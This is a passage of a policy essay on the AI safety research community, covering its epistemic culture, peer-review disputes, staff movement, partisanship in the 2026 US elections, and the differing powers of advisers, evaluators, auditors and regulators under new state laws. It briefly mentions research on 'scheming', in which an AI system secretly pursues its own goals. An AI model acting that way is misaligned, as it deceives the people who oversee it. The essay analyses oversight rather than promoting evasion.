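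This supports one half of Medvetz's theory. A position between several groups can give an organisation influence even where the state is much stronger than the rest. The other half, that think tanks must balance competing demands, may apply less well there. If the government can overrule universities and companies, a think tank with its approval has less reason to worry about losing theirs.

Two organisations are too few to settle the matter, and Zhang did not set out to test Medvetz's argument. The study is still a useful warning about the British and American state institutes. An organisation may talk to all the parties and bring them together while one of them decides what the organisation can do.

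### The culture of AI safety research

Staff at different organisations may also share an epistemic culture, a common way of producing and judging knowledge. This could matter more than the position of any one employer. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues looked into this in *Fieldbuilding and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024).

A summary posted by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy argues that several overlapping groups have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community". Three sets of ideas hold it together: effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time; longtermism, which gives great weight to people who will live in the far future; and the study of existential risks, or threats to humanity's survival.

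Ahmed described the method on *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink. The team began in 2022 by looking at who received grants from the FTX Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange later collapsed. It then examined four places where the community forms and produces its ideas.

- Online communities include web forums and career advice. They bring in newcomers and help them find work on the problems that the community considers important.
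- Forecasting attaches probabilities and dates to uncertain events, such as the arrival of AI that matches human abilities. Other people can then cite the numbers.
- Research papers turn the community's worries into technical problems. Some appear only on forums, where writers build on one another's work very quickly.
- Prize competitions pay for answers to questions that the organisers have chosen, which can attract people from outside.

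The four reinforce one another. A student might find a forum, take career advice, win a prize for a paper that builds on forum posts, and then join an AI company or a policy institute. Ahmed and colleagues believe that the community keeps its influence because its members are spread across companies, universities and policy organisations.

This is a plausible account of how the community grew. But the study starts from the grants of one effective altruist fund, so the people it identifies will tend to have ties to effective altruism. It does not show how much of today's AI safety research comes from this community, particularly now that governments run their own institutes.

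Describing how people came to hold a belief does not show that the belief is false. Cancer researchers also have career advice, conferences and prizes. Ahmed, a sharp critic of the community, told Overthink that it uses institutions such as think tanks and polling organisations as they were designed to be used, and has not distorted them.

It is more useful to ask whether outsiders can find and correct the community's mistakes. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) takes up Ahmed and colleagues' concern that AI safety relies heavily on trust and reputation, and proposes a written code in response. The code would require researchers to share the materials behind their work and document their attempts to disprove their own results. This would help with ordinary research, but an evaluator that has promised a developer confidentiality could not follow the code in full.

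### The dispute over peer review

Transformer makes the most detailed case that AI safety research is too insular. Much of the research appears on preprint servers, which host papers before peer review, or on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. The AI Alignment Forum is more selective. It admits people who have earned the trust of existing members, and its moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough to qualify. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also one of the largest funders of the research that the article criticises.

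Two examples suggest that insularity does damage. Language researchers complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, ignored mainstream venues and so reinvented existing methods. Other critics compared research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts some fifty years ago to teach apes language. They warned that a small, overlapping set of authors who already worry about rogue AI may read too much into a model's behaviour. Outside reviewers would be well placed to catch both mistakes.

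Medvetz made a similar point about think tanks. He accepted that academics have fashions and pressures of their own, but argued that peer review gives them collective standards they can use to resist outside influence, and that think tanks have no equally strong filter.

The usual reason given for skipping peer review is that journals and conferences are too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. People who expect human-level AI within a couple of years are especially reluctant to wait. Peer review in computer science also works badly. It is unpaid and laborious, and enough reviewers have handed the job to ChatGPT that ICML, a leading conference, condemned the practice.

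It would be absurd to hold back a pre-release test until a committee had approved it, since the model would already be in use.

The argument is weaker for methods because they stay in use for years. An evaluator could publish a test result immediately and still send the method behind it to reviewers who have never met the team.

The slowness of academic venues may not be the real reason that AI safety researchers outside universities avoid them. In 2023 Krueger listed the explanations such researchers had given him. According to Transformer, they said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were busy and nobody wanted to. Only the last explanation has much to do with time, though this was an informal list and not a survey.

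The criticism also applies to only part of AI safety research, because a large body of it appears at academic conferences. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2026) collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and classed 2,874 as purely about safety. They left out preprints, so their figures cannot show how much safety research goes unreviewed.

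Their main finding is a different kind of insularity, with 83.1% of the co-author links they measured staying within either AI safety or AI ethics. AI ethics deals mostly with present harms such as biased hiring software. The divide may be less stark than that, because about half of the authors in the network had a mixed record. Still, 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two groups. Peer review alone evidently does not lead researchers to work with people who see the problem differently.

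### Movement of staff

People who move between AI developers, nonprofits and government carry knowledge and loyalties with them. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR, and Transformer reports that several of METR's researchers also came from frontier developers. Jacob Hilton worked at OpenAI until 2023 and now runs the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Paul Christiano also worked at OpenAI before he founded the centre, and by 2025 he was head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

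Staff also come from funders. METR has hired people who used to work at Coefficient Giving and at Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors.

Funded fellowships offer a way into government for people who have never worked there. Some fellows from GovAI's donor-funded programme have gone on to government jobs. MATS pairs new researchers with experienced mentors and is backed by donors close to effective altruism. Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years. Donors help decide who gets the training and contacts that make a candidate attractive to governments, though they do not choose whom governments hire.

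These careers differ from those in Medvetz's database, where the most common two-sector combination was academia and the state. Only about 9% of his experts had careers combining government and business. In AI safety, companies supply much of the expertise that universities supplied to Brookings. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper presented at a sociology conference in August 2026, describes AI safety as a "space between fields" and finds that researchers with mixed credentials link universities to companies.

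There are good reasons for this movement. Few people know how to test a frontier model, and most of them learned by working on one. Governments that refused to hire them would have to rely even more on what developers tell them. The people Transformer interviewed generally thought that researchers handle the resulting tensions in good faith.

Evaluators, officials and developers risk sharing the same assumptions because they have the same friends and former colleagues. Conflict-of-interest rules can deal with shareholdings and job offers but can't do much about friendship. Some people, however, leave a developer because they disagree with it, as Barnes partly did, and may judge it more harshly than a stranger would. A list of former employers is therefore weak evidence of bias in either direction. Comparing how former employees and other evaluators judge the same company would be more informative,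 but nobody seems to have done this.

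## Partisanship: party ties, ideology and advocacy

Politicians who dislike an advisory organisation's findings often call it partisan. They may mean that it has ties to a political party, follows an ideology such as conservatism, or campaigns for a cause.

Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation has party ties because it works with the Christian Democrats. The Cato Institute in Washington has a libertarian ideology, and its principles sometimes help its opponents. Its *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* defends data centres but accepts that local communities should be free to reject them. The Center for AI Safety was advocating a cause when it organised its statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which people of any party could sign.

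Party institutes, ideological institutes and campaign groups each create a different problem for an official who wants advice. A party institute may change its position when the party's leaders change theirs. An ideological institute's positions are more stable, but officials can often guess its conclusion before the study begins. A campaign group may be neutral on other subjects but already have a position on the one the official has asked about.

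### The case for party think tanks

On Think Tanks' *The brains behind the party* (2026) argues that party ties, which most people treat as a defect in a think tank, can be useful. Parties choose leaders, organise legislatures and form governments. If a party has nobody who can turn evidence into a programme, it will not use even excellent research by independent institutes. A party think tank can prepare policies while the party is in opposition and train the people who will later become ministers.

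The political scientists Britt Vande Walle and Sarah de Lange sort party think tanks by what they do and for whom. Some help with their party's internal work, some research policy, some promote the party's ideas to the public, and some develop its doctrine over many years.

A party think tank needs enough independence to do more than promote the party's positions, but if it is too independent, the party ignores it. Vande Walle found that Dutch and Flemish party think tanks with direct public funding and more autonomy were better able to support long-term thinking. This is only modest evidence that autonomy helps, because parties that already value long-term thinking may allow their think tanks more of it.

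The argument is convincing for policy programmes but much less so for tests. A Democratic think tank could do useful work on what Democrats should do about AI agents, and readers would expect it to apply Democratic values. If the same think tank measured whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, Republicans would have a reason to doubt the result and no easy way to check it.

### Ideology and citations

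American think tanks rarely belong to parties, but many have an ideological leaning. For *Have Think Tanks in Washington D.C. Become Politicized?*, Gilroy (2012) compiled a database of the city's think tanks from 1910 to 2010. Their number grew fivefold from the late 1970s, and those with an identifiable ideology, most of them conservative, came to outnumber the rest. He names weak parties as one cause, alongside tax rules and polarisation. The role of weak parties fits On Think Tanks' argument, since other organisations have to do the thinking that parties do not.

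In the draft working paper *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (2026), Kim, Furnas and Wang examined how ideology affects the use of research. They traced citations among about 2 million American policy documents published between 1998 and 2021 by more than 200 think tanks and 100 government bodies.

They classed each think tank as left-leaning, right-leaning or non-ideological. They first used an existing score based on the positions that organisations took on bills in Congress between 2005 and 2016. A think tank counted as right-leaning if its score was more conservative than those of the most moderate quarter of Republican members, and a matching rule applied to the left. They also counted members of the State Policy Network, a conservative alliance, as right-leaning. They then searched the mission statements of the remaining think tanks for ideological keywords.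 In total, they classed 104 think tanks as non-ideological, 72 as left-leaning and 49 as right-leaning.

Some labels are surprising, such as "non-ideological" for the American Enterprise Institute, which most observers call conservative, and for the American Civil Liberties Union. Random errors of this kind would make the camps look less separate than they are, so they do not undermine the main findings.

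Congressional committees cited left-leaning think tanks more when Democrats controlled the chamber and right-leaning ones more when Republicans did. The swing was larger in the House than in the Senate. Left-leaning think tanks cited one another about ten times as often as they cited right-leaning ones, while the equivalent ratio for right-leaning think tanks was a little more than two. The ratios are not directly comparable, because there were more left-leaning think tanks to cite. Left-leaning think tanks also increasingly favoured their own side over time, while right-leaning ones showed no clear trend.

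Think tanks that cited science in a larger share of their documents were cited more by other think tanks, including those that were highly cited themselves. This held across the political spectrum. Citations between documents that both drew on science were also less likely to stay within one political camp. In these cases, think tanks on the left and right more often cited non-ideological bodies such as RAND, but did not necessarily cite each other more.

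This is encouraging for organisations that want both parties to trust their research, but it does not prove that citing science wins trust. Kim and colleagues point out that less divisive subjects may attract more science. Citation counts also include critical citations as well as approving ones, and they exclude advice that an official receives by telephone and never cites.

The data end in September 2021, before METR existed and before any government had set up an AI safety institute. They include three bodies relevant to AI safety, all classed as non-ideological: RAND, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute illustrates how an organisation can advocate a cause forcefully without belonging to the left or the right.

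### The renamed institutes

State institutes answer to whichever party governs, so their priorities can change even if they have no party ties. A Conservative government founded the British AI Safety Institute, and a Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a team to study criminal misuse of AI jointly with the Home Office.

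The American institute's remit changed more. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It kept the job of testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks under voluntary agreements with developers. He also told it to assess the AI systems of foreign adversaries and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. That last task is trade policy, and it makes it harder for the institute to present itself as a neutral tester.

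Britain's centre-left government and the Republican administration in the United States dropped "safety" from their institutes' names within four months of each other, so the new names are poor evidence of loyalty to one party. They suggest that, in both countries, national security was easier to defend than safety. More importantly, the British institute has continued to test models under its new name.

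### Lobbying and electoral arms

American law encourages organisations to separate their research from their politics. A charity may do a limited amount of lobbying but may not support candidates. A 501(c)(4) organisation, named after a section of the tax code, may lobby freely and take some part in elections, and it does not have to name its donors publicly. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The same people can therefore run a charity that publishes research and a sister organisation that lobbies.

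The Heritage Foundation and the left-leaning Center for American Progress both have lobbying arms. So does the Center for AI Safety, whose Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the state's governor vetoed in 2024. The research organisation and its lobbying arm are legally separate, but they share a name and a reputation, so a legislator who has just heard from the lobbyist may read the research with more suspicion.

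Having a lobbying arm doesn't make an organisation's research wrong. In *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, published in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) called the November elections a success for supporters of regulation. They also wrote that AI's effect on the results for Congress was unclear, a caveat that a pure campaign group would have had little reason to add.

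As charities, METR and Redwood Research may not support candidates, but their employees may. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reports that AI safety groups and individual donors spent $48 million on Democratic and Republican races, and names Redwood's Aryan Bhatt among the donors. Critics can cite such a gift when Redwood investigates a company, even though it does not represent the employer's position. Some newspapers forbid their reporters to make political donations for this reason. Evaluators could ask the same of staff who assess developers, though this would restrict those employees' freedom.

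### The elections of 2026

Most of the money came through two networks, neither of which does research. Public First supports candidates who want stricter oversight of AI. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Public First's nonprofit had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Leading the Future wants light federal rules and has the backing of the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic and OpenAI have stressed their independence from the political groups, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026).

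The spending and results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter oversight of AI | Light federal regulation |
| Spending | Over $63 million (its own figure) | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled |

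Totals in federal filings are lower, partly because they exclude state contests such as the Florida governor's race, where Leading the Future spent over $2 million.

Both networks supported Democrats and Republicans, and their most expensive fight was over a Democratic primary for Congress. Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, lost that primary in June. Public First spent $15 million to help him, and Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him. But Andreessen and Horowitz, who fund one of the networks, gave mainly to Republicans, and their donations over the whole cycle totalled $116 million, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

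Leading the Future had a much higher success rate than Public First, but many of its candidates had safe seats. Gage finds in *The AI Factions* (2026) that Leading the Future's network lost all three competitive general-election races it chose. Public First's Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. One would expect roughly the same pattern if AI money had made no difference.

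Commentators disagree about how much AI mattered to voters. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says anger over data centres helped Democrats in key races. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside some local contests. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, though Hiscott and Hendrycks note that more people cited other issues, such as the cost of living. Hashim's reading seems safer, because voters can call many issues major factors at once.

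AI safety did not begin as a party issue. Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms now has $200 million* cites 2025 Pew polling in which half of the respondents from each party were more concerned than excited about AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, according to ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026).

By September 2026 the issue had become more partisan. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) describes attacks on effective altruism by leading figures in the Trump administration. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that Trump's allies also tried to make Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the face of AI "doomerism".

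Supporters of regulation disagree about whether to resist this. Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by technology workers that has both a super PAC and a 501(c)(4), wants Democrats to take up the issue boldly and voters to punish politicians who accept the industry's money. Public First backs both parties. Public opinion favours Guardrails' position, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Hashim expected Democrats to hold at most about 56 seats, so they would still need several Republican votes.

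Research organisations could become associated with a party because of this conflict, even if they don't change what they do. If Congress comes to see METR as aligned with Democrats, the citation patterns found by Kim and colleagues suggest that Republican committees will use its work less. This has not clearly happened yet, and METR's testimony on the Hugging Face attack went to a Republican-controlled Senate.

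### Does safety advocacy serve incumbents?

Some critics see the cause of AI safety as a cover for business interests. *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*, an opinion piece in The Dossier, argues that Amodei's proposals for outside monitors and slower development would create a cartel. It says large companies could afford to comply but start-ups could not, so the companies already ahead would keep their lead. The piece also cites Vice President JD Vance, who asked why the biggest AI companies were begging for regulation.

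Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, adds that Anthropic has promoted suspicion of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and that these compete with its closed models. He also says that Anthropic's allies help fund groups that warn about AI, as does Crozier (2026) in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*.

This charge is partly right, because fixed costs fall harder on small companies and evaluators would gain work and authority if governments made their tests compulsory. But money from the leading companies has gone to opposite sides. Brockman helped fund the network that opposes the rules Anthropic's money supports, which would be strange if regulation reliably protected market leaders. Andreessen and Horowitz's opposition is weaker evidence against the charge, because their firm invests in start-ups.

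Gage describes the Public First network as wanting binding rules for frontier developers, the same companies that critics say would benefit. A rule covering only the most capable models would not apply to most start-ups, although it would burden a newcomer trying to catch up. The critics' account would fit a rule covering every developer much better. Whether the charge holds therefore depends on the specific proposal.

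*How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports another reply, that the attacks distract from growing public concern about AI risk. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the point about costs.

Other critics have targeted the evaluators. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* presents METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack as part of a premeditated campaign. Much of its evidence is shared funders, former jobs and political donations, which show that people knew one another but not that they planned anything together. OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed the attack a month before the investigation appeared.

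A viral post also claimed that a donor's stake in Anthropic compromises METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeats the claim without verifying it, and notes that METR says it refuses money from AI developers.

### Why influence did not last

In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, Frazier (2024) described a community united by shared fears and asked whether it could win popular support. In *Existential Risk*, a thesis on the United States and China between 2015 and 2024, Kalish (2025) concluded that the community had failed to gain lasting influence over policy in either country.

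Kalish attributes the AI safety movement's limited influence to competition between great powers. The movement had many of the features that usually make a network of experts influential, but its aims conflicted with what the United States and China wanted from AI. The Biden administration was receptive at first, but political fragmentation, pressure to deregulate and the wish to deploy AI for strategic advantage then became stronger influences on US policy. China supported principles of AI ethics and gave some of the experts a role in its institutions, but put ideological conformity and national security first.

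Some events in 2026 support this explanation. The White House Accord was voluntary, and the administration opposed binding safety rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported that Leading the Future's spokesman spoke of winning the race against China. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* lists chip export controls, which serve the rivalry with China, among the measures most likely to pass the new Congress.

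Yet rivalry with China cannot easily explain why the politics changed so quickly, because it was still there when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to let states regulate AI and when politicians who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado won seats in Congress. National Law Review lists mostly domestic obstacles for the new Congress: the president's veto, the 60-vote rule, disagreements among Democrats and a short calendar. Party politics explains the timing better, though fear of China gives opponents of regulation one of their best arguments.

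Kalish may still be right that influence will not last. According to ynet, campaigners succeeded by turning an abstract fear of extinction into everyday worries about jobs, children and above all data centres. No Democratic election advertisement mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, but 659 did in this cycle. A voter who objects to a noisy data centre nearby may not care whether anyone tests the models inside it, so safety researchers may lose this support once the data centre is built elsewhere.

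American elections cannot test the Chinese half of the thesis. The two Chinese think tanks Zhang studied have some influence, but one belongs to the industry ministry and may only be promoting what the ministry already wanted.

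## Adviser, evaluator, auditor or regulator: who must act on a finding

An organisation with little lasting political influence can still change what a company does if somebody has to act on its findings. Whether anybody has to act depends on the organisation's role. An adviser gives information or recommendations that the recipient can ignore. An evaluator measures what an AI system can do or how it behaves. An auditor checks a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard and reaches a formal conclusion. A regulator applies binding rules and can punish a company that breaks them.

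People use the terms adviser, evaluator, auditor and regulator loosely, partly because all four roles may involve running the same tests. The roles differ in who sets the standard, who can compel access and who must act on the result.

| Role | Who sets the standard? | Who can compel access? | Who must act on the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Often nobody, because the client only asks a question | Nobody | Nobody |
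| Evaluator | Usually the evaluator, sometimes with the developer | Nobody, unless a contract or law provides for it | Nobody, unless the developer has promised to |
| Auditor | A legislature, a standards body or the company's own published policy | The auditor, if a contract or law gives it the right | Whoever the law or contract names |
| Regulator | The legislature or the regulator | The regulator | The company, which otherwise faces a penalty |

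Suppose a test shows that a model gives useful help with making a dangerous pathogen. An adviser could recommend that ministers restrict such models. An evaluator could report the result to the developer and, if its agreement allows, to the public. An auditor would check whether the developer had done what it promised to do at that level of capability, and state a conclusion that an insurer or a court might rely on. Only a regulator could order the developer to withdraw the model.

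An organisation can have different roles in different pieces of work. METR evaluates models for developers and also has a contract to help the European AI Office, which is a regulator. A METR measurement may oblige nobody to act when it goes to OpenAI, but may contribute to a binding decision when it goes to the AI Office.

### Why METR's early tests were not audits

METR's team tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude while it was still part of the Alignment Research Center. In a statement on the AI Alignment Forum, METR described the tests as informal pilots or research collaborations that did not amount to meaningful oversight. It was responding to people who had taken the work for an audit, and said nobody should regard it as having audited either model.

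METR gave three reasons. It worked under confidentiality agreements, so it was neither allowed nor required to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that the results would affect the decision to release the models. METR's access was also too limited for a proper evaluation. With GPT-4, it could not train the model further to bring out hidden abilities, and it never had access to the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged both limits in its documentation.

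With this statement, METR gave up credit that could have helped a young organisation a lot, that of being known as the auditor of GPT-4, though a cynic might read it as an attempt to avoid blame if the models proved dangerous. METR said its priority was the science of evaluation, and that governments, developers or other organisations could use its methods. Whether it took on a larger role would depend partly on whether governments made access compulsory.

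METR's access has improved much more than its power since then. When it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it had access to the final model and published its findings, but had no power to stop the release.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes outside assessment in much the same way. It says outsiders can check a developer's own tests, apply different methods or supply expertise the developer lacks. An outsider who only supplies expertise is advising the developer and is hardly a check on it.

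The Forum also sensibly suggests that outsiders repeat a test when a model scores just below a danger threshold, because a small error could change the decision. However, the developer would choose when to call them in and how much to show them. The Forum's guide doesn't cover auditing or compliance with regulations.

### What an audit would require

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes audits in which outsiders verify a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. These auditors need deep and secure access to information that is not public. "Verify" here means only to confirm whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's statement of how much computing power it used to train a model.

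The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, theft or tampering, and social harms such as addiction to AI. It would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, because tests of a single model can mislead.

For example, an auditor might attack the public version of a model and find that its safeguards work well, but the company might keep the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, on poorly protected internal servers. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the safeguards. The test results would be accurate, but it would be wrong to conclude from them that the company had the risk under control. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error.

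They propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

At **Level 1 (limited assurance)**, the auditors study one system for a few weeks or months. They send requests to several versions of the model, read its chain of thought, switch safety filters on and off, and see some internal documents. After three weeks, for example, they could report that they found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. They could easily miss an ability that takes skill to bring out, or anything the company chose to hide. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other professions would not call this an audit.

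A Level 2 (moderate assurance) audit takes months at least. Auditors see part of the model's internal workings, samples of training and testing logs, past incidents and records of decisions, and they interview staff from several departments. They repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examine is the one customers use. They could conclude that the company ran its tests as described and followed its own release procedure. An audit at this level would expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but the auditors still assume that the parts they sampled are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving them.

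At **Level 3 (high assurance)**, auditors stay for several years, have full access to every model and may examine any decision. They also track how the company uses its computing power, which should reveal a large undisclosed training run. They could conclude that no undisclosed run above an agreed size had taken place. A company could still fool them by tampering with the monitoring tools.

**Level 4 (very high assurance).** The auditors assume the company is trying to cheat. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections, whistleblowers can earn rewards, and the hardware produces cryptographic evidence of what it has run. Brundage and colleagues would use this level to check, for example, whether the United States and China are keeping an agreement on AI safety.

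They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a Level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a Level 2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend Level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

Their timetable looks optimistic. In January 2026 they expected Level 2 to be ready by the middle of the year, and thought Level 3 might follow in early 2027 if large investments began soon. The first embedded evaluations began only in October and seem to fall between Levels 1 and 2. METR has far more access at Anthropic than Level 1 requires, but it published its first large result after only three weeks. At OpenAI, Transluce's stay is also short for Level 2, and Apollo's longer stay will focus on one kind of risk.

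Several of the paper's co-authors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would probably gain work if auditing became normal. The scale is still useful because it makes auditors say what they could have missed, so a reader of a Level 1 report would know not to treat it as a verdict on the company.

A higher level makes a finding more reliable but doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. A company could ignore a Level 4 finding if no law or contract attached a consequence to it. Brundage and colleagues accept that auditing needs meaningful standards and strong incentives to comply with them. They suggest that governments should require audits of their AI suppliers, and that audits would give insurers the information needed to offer cover.

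One partial remedy proposed for auditors who cannot compel access is to do as financial auditors do and draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses to show them something without good reason. This would give the company a reason to cooperate, provided that someone whose opinion matters to it reads the report.

### What state institutes can compel

Most government testers have little power over developers. Araujo and colleagues found that the first state institutes began without regulatory powers, and the British and American institutes still test models under voluntary agreements. They can publish technical guidance, carry out research and report their findings to their governments, but they cannot demand access to a model, delay its release or order a developer to fix it.

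These institutes are evaluators of developers' models and advisers to their own governments. A minister who receives an alarming result can still propose a law or refuse to buy the product. Developers know this, so they probably take a voluntary request from a state institute more seriously than the same request from METR.

One argument for keeping testing voluntary is that a developer may show more to a body that cannot punish it. Brundage and colleagues also credit British and American testing with finding problems that companies then fixed before release. But these successes are poor evidence of how often voluntary testing works, because companies have more reason to publicise weaknesses they fixed than ones they left alone. Critics cited by Araujo and colleagues also worry that the institutes' close relationship with industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality.

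Under the European Union's AI Act, the European AI Office can demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate the model and have the provider fined. Its enforcement powers over these models took effect in August 2026.

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, offers developers a way to show that they comply with the act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign promise to have independent outside evaluators test models that pose "systemic risk", meaning risk on a very large scale. They are exempt if the model is similar in safety to one already assessed, or if they have looked for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. The second exemption could matter a good deal because there are so few evaluators. Outside evaluators cannot force a company to act on their findings under the code, but those findings can reach an office that has the power to do so.

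### How law is turning evaluators into verifiers

American states have begun to give outside assessments legal status. California's governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, creates the legal category of the independent verification organisation (IVO), a body the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. The nonprofit Fathom sponsored the bill, as ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* reports.

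According to the bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how organisations apply, what criteria they must meet and when it can suspend them. The bill does not require any company to hire one of these organisations. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the court may treat an audit as relevant evidence, but the audit does not settle the case.

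An earlier version would have given developers a much larger reward. Private bodies approved by the state's attorney general could have certified models as safe, as the drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. A court would then have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. The final version is wiser because methods of evaluation are still immature, and the presumption would have made an injured person bear the consequences of a mistaken certificate.

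Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, survey this and other American measures. They say would-be IVOs must be designated by 2028, but the statute sets that deadline only for the agency's preparations.

The second Californian law, AB 1405, regulates auditors more directly. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered" audit, which examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor must give the company a report that describes any deficiencies, suggests remedies where appropriate and lists what the auditor could not assess. The law does not itself require the company to fix the deficiencies. An auditor who breaks the rules can lose its registration and be referred to the attorney general.

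California has therefore started to regulate auditors before requiring AI developers to undergo audits. This order makes some sense because a compulsory audit is of little use without competent auditors. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit" and that the laws were a first step towards auditing requirements.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to have an independent third party audit their compliance every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits become compulsory a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

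The act summarised in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) addresses two of the three questions. It sets requirements for access and for the publication of audit results, so the auditor does not depend entirely on the developer's goodwill. Developers must also implement a published safety framework, so an audit showing that a company ignored its framework would be evidence that it had broken the law, and state officials could then act.

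The legislature lists the subjects that the framework must cover, including catastrophic risk, cybersecurity and the internal use of models, but the developer writes the framework and so sets the standard for its own audit. A company with weak promises might therefore pass more easily than one with ambitious ones. An auditor that only checks compliance may have to approve a policy that it would have criticised as an adviser.

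Officials will be able to learn of serious problems before the annual audit. According to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Kalkar and colleagues describe several other approaches. Connecticut has a voluntary pilot in which the state can choose up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against its own standards. A verified company can use the result to support its case in a civil lawsuit. Virginia has only commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful.

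A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require very large frontier developers to be assessed every six months by IVOs licensed through the Commerce Department. A separate discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have the department's AI centre, CAISI, license them. The draft would also override some state laws and protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. Under these proposals, CAISI would gain power by helping to regulate private verifiers, which would do much of the checking of developers.

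The White House Accord has the least legal force. A company could keep its pledge under the accord equally well by hiring an auditor to check every safety claim or an evaluator to run a few tests the evaluator finds interesting.

| Measure | Duty | Date | Consequence of a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | A state agency must set rules for designating IVOs, but nobody has to hire one | Agency's deadline is 1 January 2028 | A court may consider the audit as evidence |
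| California AB 1405 | Auditors must register before they do covered audits | 1 January 2029 | The company receives a report with suggested remedies |
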